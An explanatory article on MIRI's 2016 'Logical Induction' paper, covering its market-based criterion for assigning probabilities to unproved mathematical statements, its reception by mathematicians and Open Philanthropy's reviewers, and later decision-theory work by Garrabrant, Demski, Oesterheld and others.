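# How the 2016 Logical Induction paper was received, and what came of it

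## What the 2016 paper proved, and why MIRI wanted it

Logical induction is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and for revising those probabilities as proofs arrive. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the theory of safe AI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) stated a condition that such probabilities should meet, proved that a computer program can meet it, and derived many good properties from it. People who argue about the paper's worth tend to conflate three questions: whether the theorem is good, whether academics took it up, and whether it helped make AI safe.

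### Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

A sensible person would give a probability of one in ten that the 10^100th digit of π is a 3. The definition of π already determines the digit, so the person is uncertain only because they haven't computed it.

Standard probability theory rules out the sensible answer. If the digit is in fact a 3, then the claim that it is a 3 follows logically from any truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 3. If the digit is not a 3, the same argument forces the probability to zero. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Later writers proposed waiving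 the rule about consequences until someone proves the implication, but that does not settle what the probability should be in the meantime.

MIRI wanted the result for its work on AI safety. In talk slides also titled *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues ask how to reason about a highly capable AI system before it exists. One approach is to assume that the system will be good at things. A system that is good at choosing actions roughly obeys rational choice theory, and one that is good at learning from evidence roughly obeys probability theory. There was no corresponding theory for a system that is good at thinking with limited time, and the slides have a row of question marks in its place. MIRI's wider programme, agent foundations, looked for mathematical models of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and such an agent can hardly know everything about its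 own workings.

Nate Soares, a co-author, gave a more concrete example in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*. If a chess player makes an unforced losing move, an AI system that is meant to learn what people want, and that models them as perfect reasoners, would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose. The system would avoid this mistake if it modeled the player as someone who had not worked out all the consequences of the move.

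### From a forum post to a theorem

Scott Garrabrant, the lead author, has told how the result came about in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He began in June 2013 with a post on the web forum LessWrong, and soon had a scheme for spreading probability over all the ways of completing a mathematical theory. Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local meet-up, told him the scheme was either wrong or equivalent to one of Demski's own. The two worked on it together and then dropped it, because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B. (By the ordinary rules it can only raise it.)

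During a visit to MIRI in August 2014, the talk turned to late digits of π, and soon afterwards Garrabrant set a new target, the "Benford test". His example was the leading digit of the enormous numbers that the Ackermann function produces, which should be a 1 with probability log₁₀ 2, about 30 per cent. An algorithm passes if its probabilities settle on the right frequency for every sequence that looks random to any algorithm that runs fast enough. In March 2015, after six months of failed attempts, he found an algorithm that passed. He calls it "really hacky and ugly", and he became a MIRI contractor to turn it into a paper.

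He now had two algorithms. One did well on random-looking sequences but might never settle on a probability for any single sentence. The other, Demski's, settled on a consistent set of probabilities in the limit. He did not find a way to get both until February 2016, when he noticed on his walk to work that both kinds of failure let a gambler with a finite stake, who sees each day's probabilities and bets only when he likes, win without limit. Jessica Taylor pointed out that the problem would be solvable if they considered only gamblers whose bets vary continuously, and the two of them had the core of the proof that same day. The next six months went mostly into cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time the group was not sure it wanted to publish. Critch wrote in his slides that he had not expected a solution of this sort for at least a decade.

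### Prices, traders and the criterion

Each day, a program called a *deductive process* issues a finite list of proved statements, which it never retracts. The standard example lists, on day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner also posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 amounts to a probability of 30 per cent. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at these prices.

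A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at those prices. For each day, it gives a rule that turns all prices up to and including that day's into an order such as "buy three shares of this, sell two of that". A trader is efficient if a program can write down the rule for day n in time polynomial in n.

To *exploit* the prices is to have possible gains without limit and possible losses within a limit, and the definition makes "possible" exact. Call any assignment of true or false to all statements a world. A world is still open on day n if it respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. Now value the trader's cash and shares on every day, in every world still open on that day. The trader exploits the prices if this whole collection of values has a floor but no ceiling. In symbols, with Tᵢ for the trades of day i and W(·) for value in world W, the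 set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W open on day n }

is bounded below and not bounded above.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only a finite sum before the statement is proved and gains $0.50 a day afterward, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from statements that can never be proved. Suppose it buys ten shares of one statement at $0.20 each and ten of another at $0.30 each, spending $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved so far, even if nobody can ever prove which statement is true.

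The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. Any sequence of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*, which some authors call a "Garrabrant inductor". Traders may still win money, as long as there is a limit to their winnings or no limit to their losses.

The idea comes from the "Dutch book" arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. If someone prices a bet on heads at $0.60 and a bet on tails at $0.60, a bettor can sell that person both bets for $1.20 and pay out only $1 however the coin lands. Only prices that obey the laws of probability are safe from every such scheme, which is a classic reason for accepting those laws. But a bettor who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't can also run such a scheme, so a reasoner would have to know every theorem to be completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only from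 schemes that an efficient program can find.

### What the criterion does to the digits of π

Repeated betting needs more than one digit, so the example uses a sequence of statements. The statement for day n is "digit number A(n) of π is a 3", where A(n) is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit in time. The theorem depends on the assumption that one in ten of these statements is true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, picks out a subset with a different rate.

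If the price of each new statement stays at $0.30, a seller takes in $0.30 a share and pays out $1 on one share in ten, an average of $0.10 a share. The seller's average gain is $0.20 a share.

But the proofs come later and later, so a seller who deals every day accumulates unsettled bets. Say that after 1,000 sales the deductive process has settled only 100, which have brought in about $20. In the worst open world, all 900 other digits are 3s, each costing the seller $0.70, and the seller is down $610. This worst-case loss grows without limit as the backlog grows, so by the definition the seller does not exploit the market.

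The proof avoids this by limiting the trader to one share's worth of open bets at a time. The trader sells a share, waits until the digit is known, and sells again. After 100 settled sales it is about $20 up, with at most $0.70 at risk on the open one. After 1,000 it is about $200 up. An unlucky early run can lose it money, but the one-in-ten rate guarantees that bad runs eventually stop mattering, so its losses are bounded. Every digit is eventually settled and the trader can always sell again, so its gains grow without limit. Because this trader is efficient, a logical inductor cannot keep its price at $0.30. The price also cannot keep returning to $0.30, or to any other fixed level above $0.10, since a trader could wait for those days to sell. Similarly, a trader that buys at low prices prevents the price from staying at, or repeatedly returning to, any fixed level below $0.10. The price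 of the nth statement on day n therefore tends to $0.10, and moves to $0 or $1 only as the digit becomes known.

### Why such prices exist

It is not obvious that any prices meet the criterion, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and each reacts to the prices that are supposed to keep it from exploiting the market.

The construction first combines all the efficient traders into one, called the *trading firm*. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. For each trader it makes versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down any order that could take a version past its budget in some open world. It then adds all the versions together with rapidly shrinking weights (2^(−k−b) for trader number k with budget b), which limit the firm's total possible losses to $2. If any one trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, because it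 would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gain and lose at most $2. The construction therefore only has to find prices that the firm can't exploit.

Beating the firm means finding prices at which it has no profitable trade, and the proof uses Taylor's continuity condition to show that such prices exist. It takes any trial prices and raises each one by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at $1 and $0. If the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the firm can only be buying shares at $1 or selling them at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The program approximates these prices by searching through fractions until the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in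 any world, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.

So the seller of π digits may not jump at some threshold from selling nothing to selling a whole share. It might sell nothing at $0.15, half a share at $0.175 and a full share at $0.20. The theorem would fail without this continuity condition. If traders could buy the statement "my price today is below $0.50" when its price is below $0.50 and sell it at $0.50 or above, no price would make them stop trading. With continuous orders, the price approaches $0.50 so closely that no efficient trader can compute which side it is on.

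### What follows, and what does not

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements that earlier writers had put on good reasoning about logic. They designed their algorithm to meet two: a program can compute the probabilities, and no efficient bettor can exploit them. Ten more requirements follow as theorems. That is probably the best argument that the criterion captures something real, although they grant that people may disagree about how well it meets some of the ten.

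The price of every statement converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution that gives theorems probability 1 and contradictions probability 0. Much cruder methods can do this too, but they don't learn to predict results ahead of proof. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices also come to reflect logical relations between statements. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible answers come to sum to $1 long before anyone can finish running it.

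The prices are also calibrated: 80 per cent of statements priced near 80 cents turn out true, provided that the frequency settles down. A statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. A logical inductor also has a property called self-trust. Roughly, its present probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability being above 95 per cent, is at least about 95 per cent, even if its present unconditional probability is low. MIRI was particularly interested in this property because Gödel's theorems rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems of formal proof.

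Nearly all of this holds only in the limit. One could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from a finite number of bad days. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the price of the 10^100th digit on any particular day, which was the original puzzle. No program can compute in general how long convergence takes, because it could then also decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. "Logical Induction" describes the algorithm's "abysmal runtime" and says that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on a chosen question. One of the unmet requirements, becoming certain of a general law as more of its instances are confirmed, is impossible for any computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit.

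The authors wanted logical induction to be compared with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. Solomonoff described an ideal predictor of observations that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and shifts weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run it, but the same method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Logical induction applies a similar method to mathematics, with traders as the experts. A hypothesis in Solomonoff's scheme has to predict the data, whereas a trader can improve the prices by betting on a single pattern, for instance that a statement and its double negation should have the same price. The authors hoped that practical methods would grow out of logical induction as they had out of Solomonoff's theory. They also expected logical inductors to be useful sooner as replacements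 for the omniscient reasoners of game theory and economics.

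## First reactions and publication, 2016–2017

### Aaronson's recommendation

On 9 October 2016, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gave the paper one paragraph in "Stuff That's Happened", a blog round-up that also covered the US election, his new work on computing with time travel, and several papers by his students and others (Aaronson 2016, *Archive for October, 2016*). He called "Logical Induction" a "major 130-page paper" and wrote that it addressed his readers' recurring question of how anyone can sensibly give a probability to a claim about a distant digit of π. He described the answer as a market in "mathematical truth futures", where no polynomial-time trader should be able to win an infinite amount by spotting patterns not reflected in the prices. He added that he couldn't do the work justice in a paragraph, and hoped that mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists, AI researchers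 and economists would give it the attention it deserved.

Aaronson recommended the paper warmly, but he did not assess any proof or compare the result with earlier work. He also already knew the work, since the authors later thanked him for comments and discussions. MIRI pointed readers to his blog in its fundraising post that autumn. On 12 October MIRI (2016) held a public question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want their money and work to do the most good. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, said there, as a point in MIRI's favour, that Aaronson thought the paper "important and theoretically interesting", which is a little stronger than what Aaronson had written.

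### The argument about analogy

Mathematicians had already discussed the paper in September on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opened the discussion on the 19th with examples of probabilities that mathematicians already use. They judge how likely famous conjectures are to be true. Before trying any division, they put the chance that a huge number N is prime at about 1/ln N. They also use the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics to estimate how often algebraic objects called class groups take a given form. Yuan then asked what makes such probabilities reasonable.

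Coherence, the obvious standard for assigning probabilities to statements, is too strong. An assignment is coherent if it gives 1 to tautologies, gives equivalent statements the same probability, and always satisfies P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic is equivalent to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, the mathematical structures in which they all hold. A coherent reasoner can be unsure which of these structures is the true whole numbers, but not about a digit of π, because the digit is the same in all of them.

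Yuan was excited that logical induction gets around this, and hoped, "very speculatively", that it would shed light on informal probabilistic arguments in mathematics, such as Boklan and Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes (primes of the form 2^(2^n) + 1) beyond those already known. When a reader asked how the inductor works, another reader, Oscar Cunningham, correctly explained the trading firm and the fixed-point argument.

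David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, following George Pólya, wanted something else from such a theory, an account of how confidence in a formula should rise when it agrees with a known result. In his example, someone has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring, as a correct formula must. If there was also a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this test anyway, the chance of a pass was 60 per cent, and confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. The person already knew the area of a ring, and has learned only that the formula agrees with it.

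Corfield thought that analogy was the most important source of such beliefs. Leonhard Euler found the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers by factorising (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial. The theorem that justified this, due to Karl Weierstrass, belonged to a framework that Euler did not have, which leaves open why he expected the resemblance to hold. Corfield also quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman has since proved. Experts had no shared view of it until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Evidence for that conjecture then convinced them of the Poincaré conjecture too, although none of the evidence bore directly on it.

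Corfield expected "very little" from logical induction on this subject. He cited Desideratum 15 from the paper's list of requirements, which the paper's algorithm does not meet. It requires that a method be able to target specific claims that matter for a decision and reason about them as efficiently as possible.

Mike Shulman, a mathematician, didn't see the connection. He took Desideratum 15 to be about whether one can direct the inductor to look for evidence about a chosen statement. If no method could do that, he wrote, mathematical truth might be "nonlocal", with no way to tell in advance which statements bear on which. He said this would be remarkable but wouldn't explain how mathematicians get their hunches. He thought the better question was whether this algorithm, or any like it, could detect analogies, but said he hadn't read how it worked and couldn't judge.

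Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that in a certain sense a logical inductor detects every analogy that can be detected in polynomial time. Suppose the statements φ₁, φ₂, … are about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … are about another, and both sequences are easy to write down but hard to decide. If φₙ and ψₙ are usually either both true or both false, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the price of ψₙ, except where a gap between the two prices predicts φₙ even better. Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies come as two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed and offered a broader argument. If human mathematicians have some procedure for making creative leaps that turn out right, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could bet using that procedure, and the inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate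 as the mathematicians.

This is a good answer to Shulman, because the criterion allows analogy and an inductor can't keep ignoring an analogy that traders can repeatedly profit from. It is a much weaker answer to Corfield. To exploit the prices, a trader needs an endless supply of similar bets that eventually get settled, but there is only one Poincaré conjecture, and Euler's leap concerned one function. A trader who bet on either would win only a fixed sum, which the criterion permits. The argument from creative leaps also takes the mathematician's procedure as given. It implies that an inductor would eventually match Euler if his judgement runs in polynomial time, but it doesn't explain what he was doing.

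Yuan wrote that how people use analogy was probably a matter for cognitive science, whereas the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. That distinction seems fair, but such a mathematician would surely want to choose what to think about, so Desideratum 15 remains a gap even by Yuan's standard.

The discussion went on for another week, and the later comments mostly pointed to related work. Terence Tao mentioned the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal for a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory, but said it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the resources that reasoning uses. In the last comment, Nate Soares answered that he hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and asked Baez which directions he would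 like to see.

### From preprint to conference paper

Garrabrant and colleagues also posted the paper to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity on 21 September, as report TR16-154. Complexity theorists read this archive, but it does not referee papers as a journal does. On 28 November Andrew Critch (2016) presented the result at the University of Pennsylvania's Logic and Computation Seminar, under the name "Garrabrant induction".

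In the October question session, someone asked whether MIRI would submit the paper for peer review. The questioner also asked whether MIRI still agreed with its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said around 2008 that people who complained about the lack of peer review would find something else to object to if MIRI fixed it. Bensinger replied, "We're submitting 'Logical Induction' for publication, yeah", but did not answer the second question. When asked about the year's biggest mistake, Soares said that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results, including this paper.

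Another questioner asked how the paper would be received. A supporter of the paper replied with a forecast for machine-learning researchers who find AIXI useful (AIXI is an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff's theory of induction to choosing actions). The supporter gave a 70 per cent chance that, of those who spent a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40 per cent would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The supporter thought researchers with no use for Solomonoff's theory would probably not find the paper compelling.

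*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is the peer-reviewed version. It appeared at TARK 2017, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, and was published in the proceedings (EPTCS volume 251, pages 221–235). It keeps the main definitions, the statement that logical inductors exist, and eleven theorems about how they behave. For lack of space, it leaves out the construction and the proofs, apart from two short sketches, and refers readers to the full paper.

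They also cut the list of requirements from seventeen to the twelve that logical inductors meet, dropping Desideratum 15. They return to the issue it raised near the end, where they concede, among other drawbacks, that their inductor does not "think about what to think about". Elsewhere they call the way it updates its beliefs "not very transparent", which is close to Corfield's complaint.

Some of the theorems they kept show the strength of the result. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. But for any efficiently generated list of programs that never finish, and any computable time limit, however large, the inductor's price for "program n finishes within its limit" goes to zero as n increases, even if the axioms can't prove that the program runs forever. It follows that if the inductor's axioms are consistent, its price for "the axioms produce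 no contradiction within the limit" goes to one.

The short version also explains why self-trust needs careful wording. One example is the statement "my later probability for this statement will be below 95 per cent". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above 95 per cent, it should conclude that the statement is false and give it a probability of about zero. Always adopting its later confidence would be a mistake here, so the theorem gives the reasoner slightly imprecise information about its later probabilities.

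The authors do not explain the new title, but they may have chosen it for the audience at TARK, which includes people who study the logic of knowledge. "Logical omniscience" is an established term in that field, so they would have recognised the problem at once.

The full paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The TARK referees may well have consulted it, but the paper they accepted contains no proof of the main theorem.

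### What the funder's reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, had to assess MIRI's research to decide on a grant. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five. Twelve reviewers, four of the foundation's technical advisers and eight outside academics, helped assess the four results that existed in writing. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Daniel Dewey of the foundation's staff and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers. Both wrote reviews of it, but the foundation published only the reviews of three of the four written results.

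The foundation reported that reviewers had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one exception. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave $500,000, partly because few others had worked on these risks for so long and it was unsure of its own assessment. This was the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

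Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the individual judgements. The exception was a paper on getting a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The other two papers led directly to logical induction. "Inductive Coherence" gave probabilities that respect logical relations between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" dealt with learning from patterns when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays.

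One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" did not see why its properties were the right ones to want. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and a user who stopped it early would have no guarantee that its current probability was close to the final one. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the area but thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". An adviser objected that the paper was about a reasoner's strength, not its safety. A system that misses some patterns can be safe if it is suitably unsure about them, while one that meets the paper's condition might still be certain of something false after a finite amount of computing, so long as more computing would eventually correct it.

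The delays paper fared worse. One outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the proof of an important lemma, and Jessica Taylor then published clarifications.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this. He agreed that neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own". MIRI was interested in the difficulty of combining the two methods, which logical induction had since overcome. He defended the "doubly exponential" running time as progress, because existing ideals of induction are not computable at all. He thought the real disagreement about safety was over how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without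 a principled understanding of how it reasons. He expected this to be much harder than the advisers did, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

The question of why anyone should want these particular properties has a better answer for logical induction, because they all follow from one condition about betting. The complaints about running time and early stopping still apply in full, since the criterion allows any prices on a finite number of days. The adviser's point about strength and safety also applies. In the October question session, Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two, or perhaps three, of MIRI's big open problems, but he also said that it "isn't that big a result" and was not itself a tool for aligning AI systems.

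Soares had also sent the foundation predictions before the reviews came in. For "Inductive Coherence" he expected outside reviewers to say "meh" with 60 per cent probability, and "good" or "bad" with 20 per cent each. For the delays paper he gave "good" only 8 per cent, though he guessed that someone of Aaronson's calibre would be at least a little excited to see the two papers together. He was mostly right, but he had said he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer thought he had found some. The foundation noted that MIRI had predicted an unimpressed response whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was sound, the reviews were only weak evidence against the research, and Soares's accuracy in forecasting them didn't support it.

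A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the decision largely to two things. The foundation had by then made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It had also received "a very positive review" of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. The foundation said that this researcher was generally regarded as outstanding in the field, and that it had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI told its supporters that the foundation had come to view its technical output more favourably following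 the paper.

The foundation did not publish the review or the reviewer's name, so outsiders cannot tell whether the praise was for the mathematics, its use for safety, or both. It also wrote that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab on the strength of such a review alone. On balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it thought there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

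## Research that built on the result or challenged it, 2016–2026

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for a better theory of logical inductors and for progress in applying them to agents. Their talk slides give short sets of axioms for the ideal chooser of economics and for the ideal Bayesian, but none yet for a logical inductor. The slides also list about ten results in economics and game theory that assume logical omniscience, from Nash equilibrium to auction theory, and suggest redoing such work for reasoners with limited time. Critch added that a similar approach might work for decision theory, which had seemed out of reach. By that October, MIRI's researchers could write down agents that used a logical inductor to model the world, and in some cases these agents came to have sensible beliefs about their own actions and those of others.

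### What would happen if the agent acted otherwise

To choose well, an agent needs to know what would follow from actions it will not take. Seven months after *Logical Induction* came out, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that a logical inductor does not necessarily provide this knowledge.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10 each day and wants as much money as possible. It looks up a logical inductor's expected payoff conditional on each action and takes the action with the higher figure. Garrabrant described a logical inductor that leads the agent to take the $5 forever, although it ought to learn to take the $10. One trader starts out with most of the market's wealth. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. These bets are conditional, so bets about taking the $10 are refunded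 if the agent doesn't take it. The trader's bets make the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes the $5. The trader is right about the $5 and gets a refund on the $10, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A trader who knows better can't make money by correcting the price, because its bets on the $10 are refunded too.

Sam Eisenstat replied that this particular case can be fixed. The agent can prove what the $10 is worth, so it will choose correctly if its inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and its probabilities are always consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not". But the example was meant to illustrate situations where the agent can't prove such things and has to generalise from experience, and the fix doesn't help there.

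The obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment by requiring it to take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. The absurd bets then settle, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days. But an agent that makes many decisions would sometimes do something disastrous on purpose. Garrabrant thought a larger problem was that experiments, unlike ordinary decisions, are unpredictable.

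Suppose the agent takes either $5 or $10, and also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that its own inductor gave to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105 a day, and one that reliably took the $10 would get about $10. But the inductor can't predict on which days the agent will experiment, so the bonus is the same whichever action the experiment produces. In the agent's experiments, taking the $10 therefore always earns $5 more, so the agent settles on the $10 and loses nearly all of the bonus. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player gains by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection) against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it.

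Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns information that the agent would do better not to act on. The agent sees a random bit and then takes $5 or $10. A powerful predictor, which can't see the bit, estimates the probability that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times that probability. The best plan is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1, for an average of $57.50. But an agent that sees a 0 gets more by taking the $10, and one that sees a 1 can't change what it would have done on a 0. So it always takes the $10, and averages $10.

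Before seeing the bit, this agent would want to commit to the better plan. Garrabrant considered it a bad sign for a decision theory if an agent following the theory would want to replace it. A Bayesian agent can get the right answer by choosing a whole plan using its prior, the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence. Nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, whose successive prices do not come from updating a single prior.

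### A criterion for choices

The most substantial answer to the first obstacle was *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). It puts a requirement on an agent's choices, whereas the 2016 criterion put one on the agent's probabilities. They presented it at TARK, the conference that had published the short version of logical induction.

In each round the agent picks one of several options and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

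- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

This has the effect that Garrabrant wanted in the choice between $5 and $10. If the $10 counts as a reward of 1 and the $5 as 0.5, the hypothesis "take the $10, and promise 1" always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1, and because the agent may not overestimate on average, it has to take the $10 almost every time. No rich trader can prevent this, because the agent has to test the hypotheses it rejects.

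The theory keeps much of the 2016 criterion, including a learner judged against every efficient competitor and a guarantee that holds only in the limit. But it does not assign prices to statements, and it never defines the reward an agent would have received from an option it did not take. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that they could not simply have an agent maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, because of the problem Garrabrant had found. They could have avoided that problem with randomised experiments, but they did not want to say that a rational agent has to randomise.

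They build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward follows. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so a poor one can eventually afford to bid again. The procedure needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, a large improvement on the 2016 algorithm.

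The agent described by Oesterheld and colleagues can also handle offers that lead an omniscient agent into contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An omniscient agent would know its own choice and would therefore prefer the other option. Their agent learns to take the 0.5.

These results don't resolve Garrabrant's harder cases. The theorem behind the results requires an option that guarantees a particular payoff whenever the agent chooses it, which a reliable predictor can provide. In Garrabrant's example, the bonus depends on the inductor's own uncertain forecast, so taking the $5 guarantees very little. The criterion also depends only on the reward in the current round, so it gives the agent no reason to take the $5 when it sees a 0.

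The theory's results about games are mixed too. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure alone. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a modified criterion could also give the consistency between beliefs that logical inductors have.

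There has been less progress on getting agents to use logical induction to reason about each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, discusses programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two FairBots do cooperate with each other. FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, and Levine suggests that a program could use logical induction to have graded confidence in its opponent while it is still looking. This is close to the use Critch envisioned in his slides. Levine gives no theorem about any agent that works this way, and the open problem that follows is about the length of proofs.

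*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among many agents, handles self-reference differently from the 2016 paper. It pairs a predictor with an oracle that answers questions about what the predictor will compute. A fixed-point argument then shows that a consistent pair exists, much as the 2016 paper used Brouwer's theorem to obtain its prices.

### Garrabrant's and Demski's later work

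Garrabrant and Demski set out the programme of agent foundations in their series "Embedded Agency" (2018). It presents logical induction as progress on one of the programme's problems, alongside unsolved problems about choice. Garrabrant's next three projects have related aims but use different mathematics, and none relies on the 2016 theorem. Cartesian frames (2020) use a table to describe an agent, with its possible choices as rows, the possible environments as columns, and the resulting worlds as entries. Finite factored sets (2021) split a set of possible worlds into independent factors and use them to work out the order of variables in time. Geometric rationality (2022) studies choices that maximise a geometric average instead of an ordinary one, with applications to betting and bargaining.

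Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* treats logical induction as a generalisation of the Bayesian account of belief change. A Bayesian changes beliefs only by conditioning on new evidence, but someone who thinks for an hour and discovers that two of their beliefs conflict also has to change something, although they have observed nothing new. In Demski's account, logical induction allows for this because its hypotheses are ways of shifting beliefs while one thinks, and Bayesian updating is a special case.

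This makes it harder to say which hypotheses are doing well. Bayesians require predictions in advance because a hypothesis can always be made to look right if its predictions can keep changing. (A market partly solves this problem, because traders have to commit money at the day's price.) In "Radical Probabilism" (2020), Demski connected this point to the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had argued that people can rationally revise their beliefs without becoming certain of any piece of evidence. Demski concluded that a change of belief can be reasonable without being a Bayesian update.

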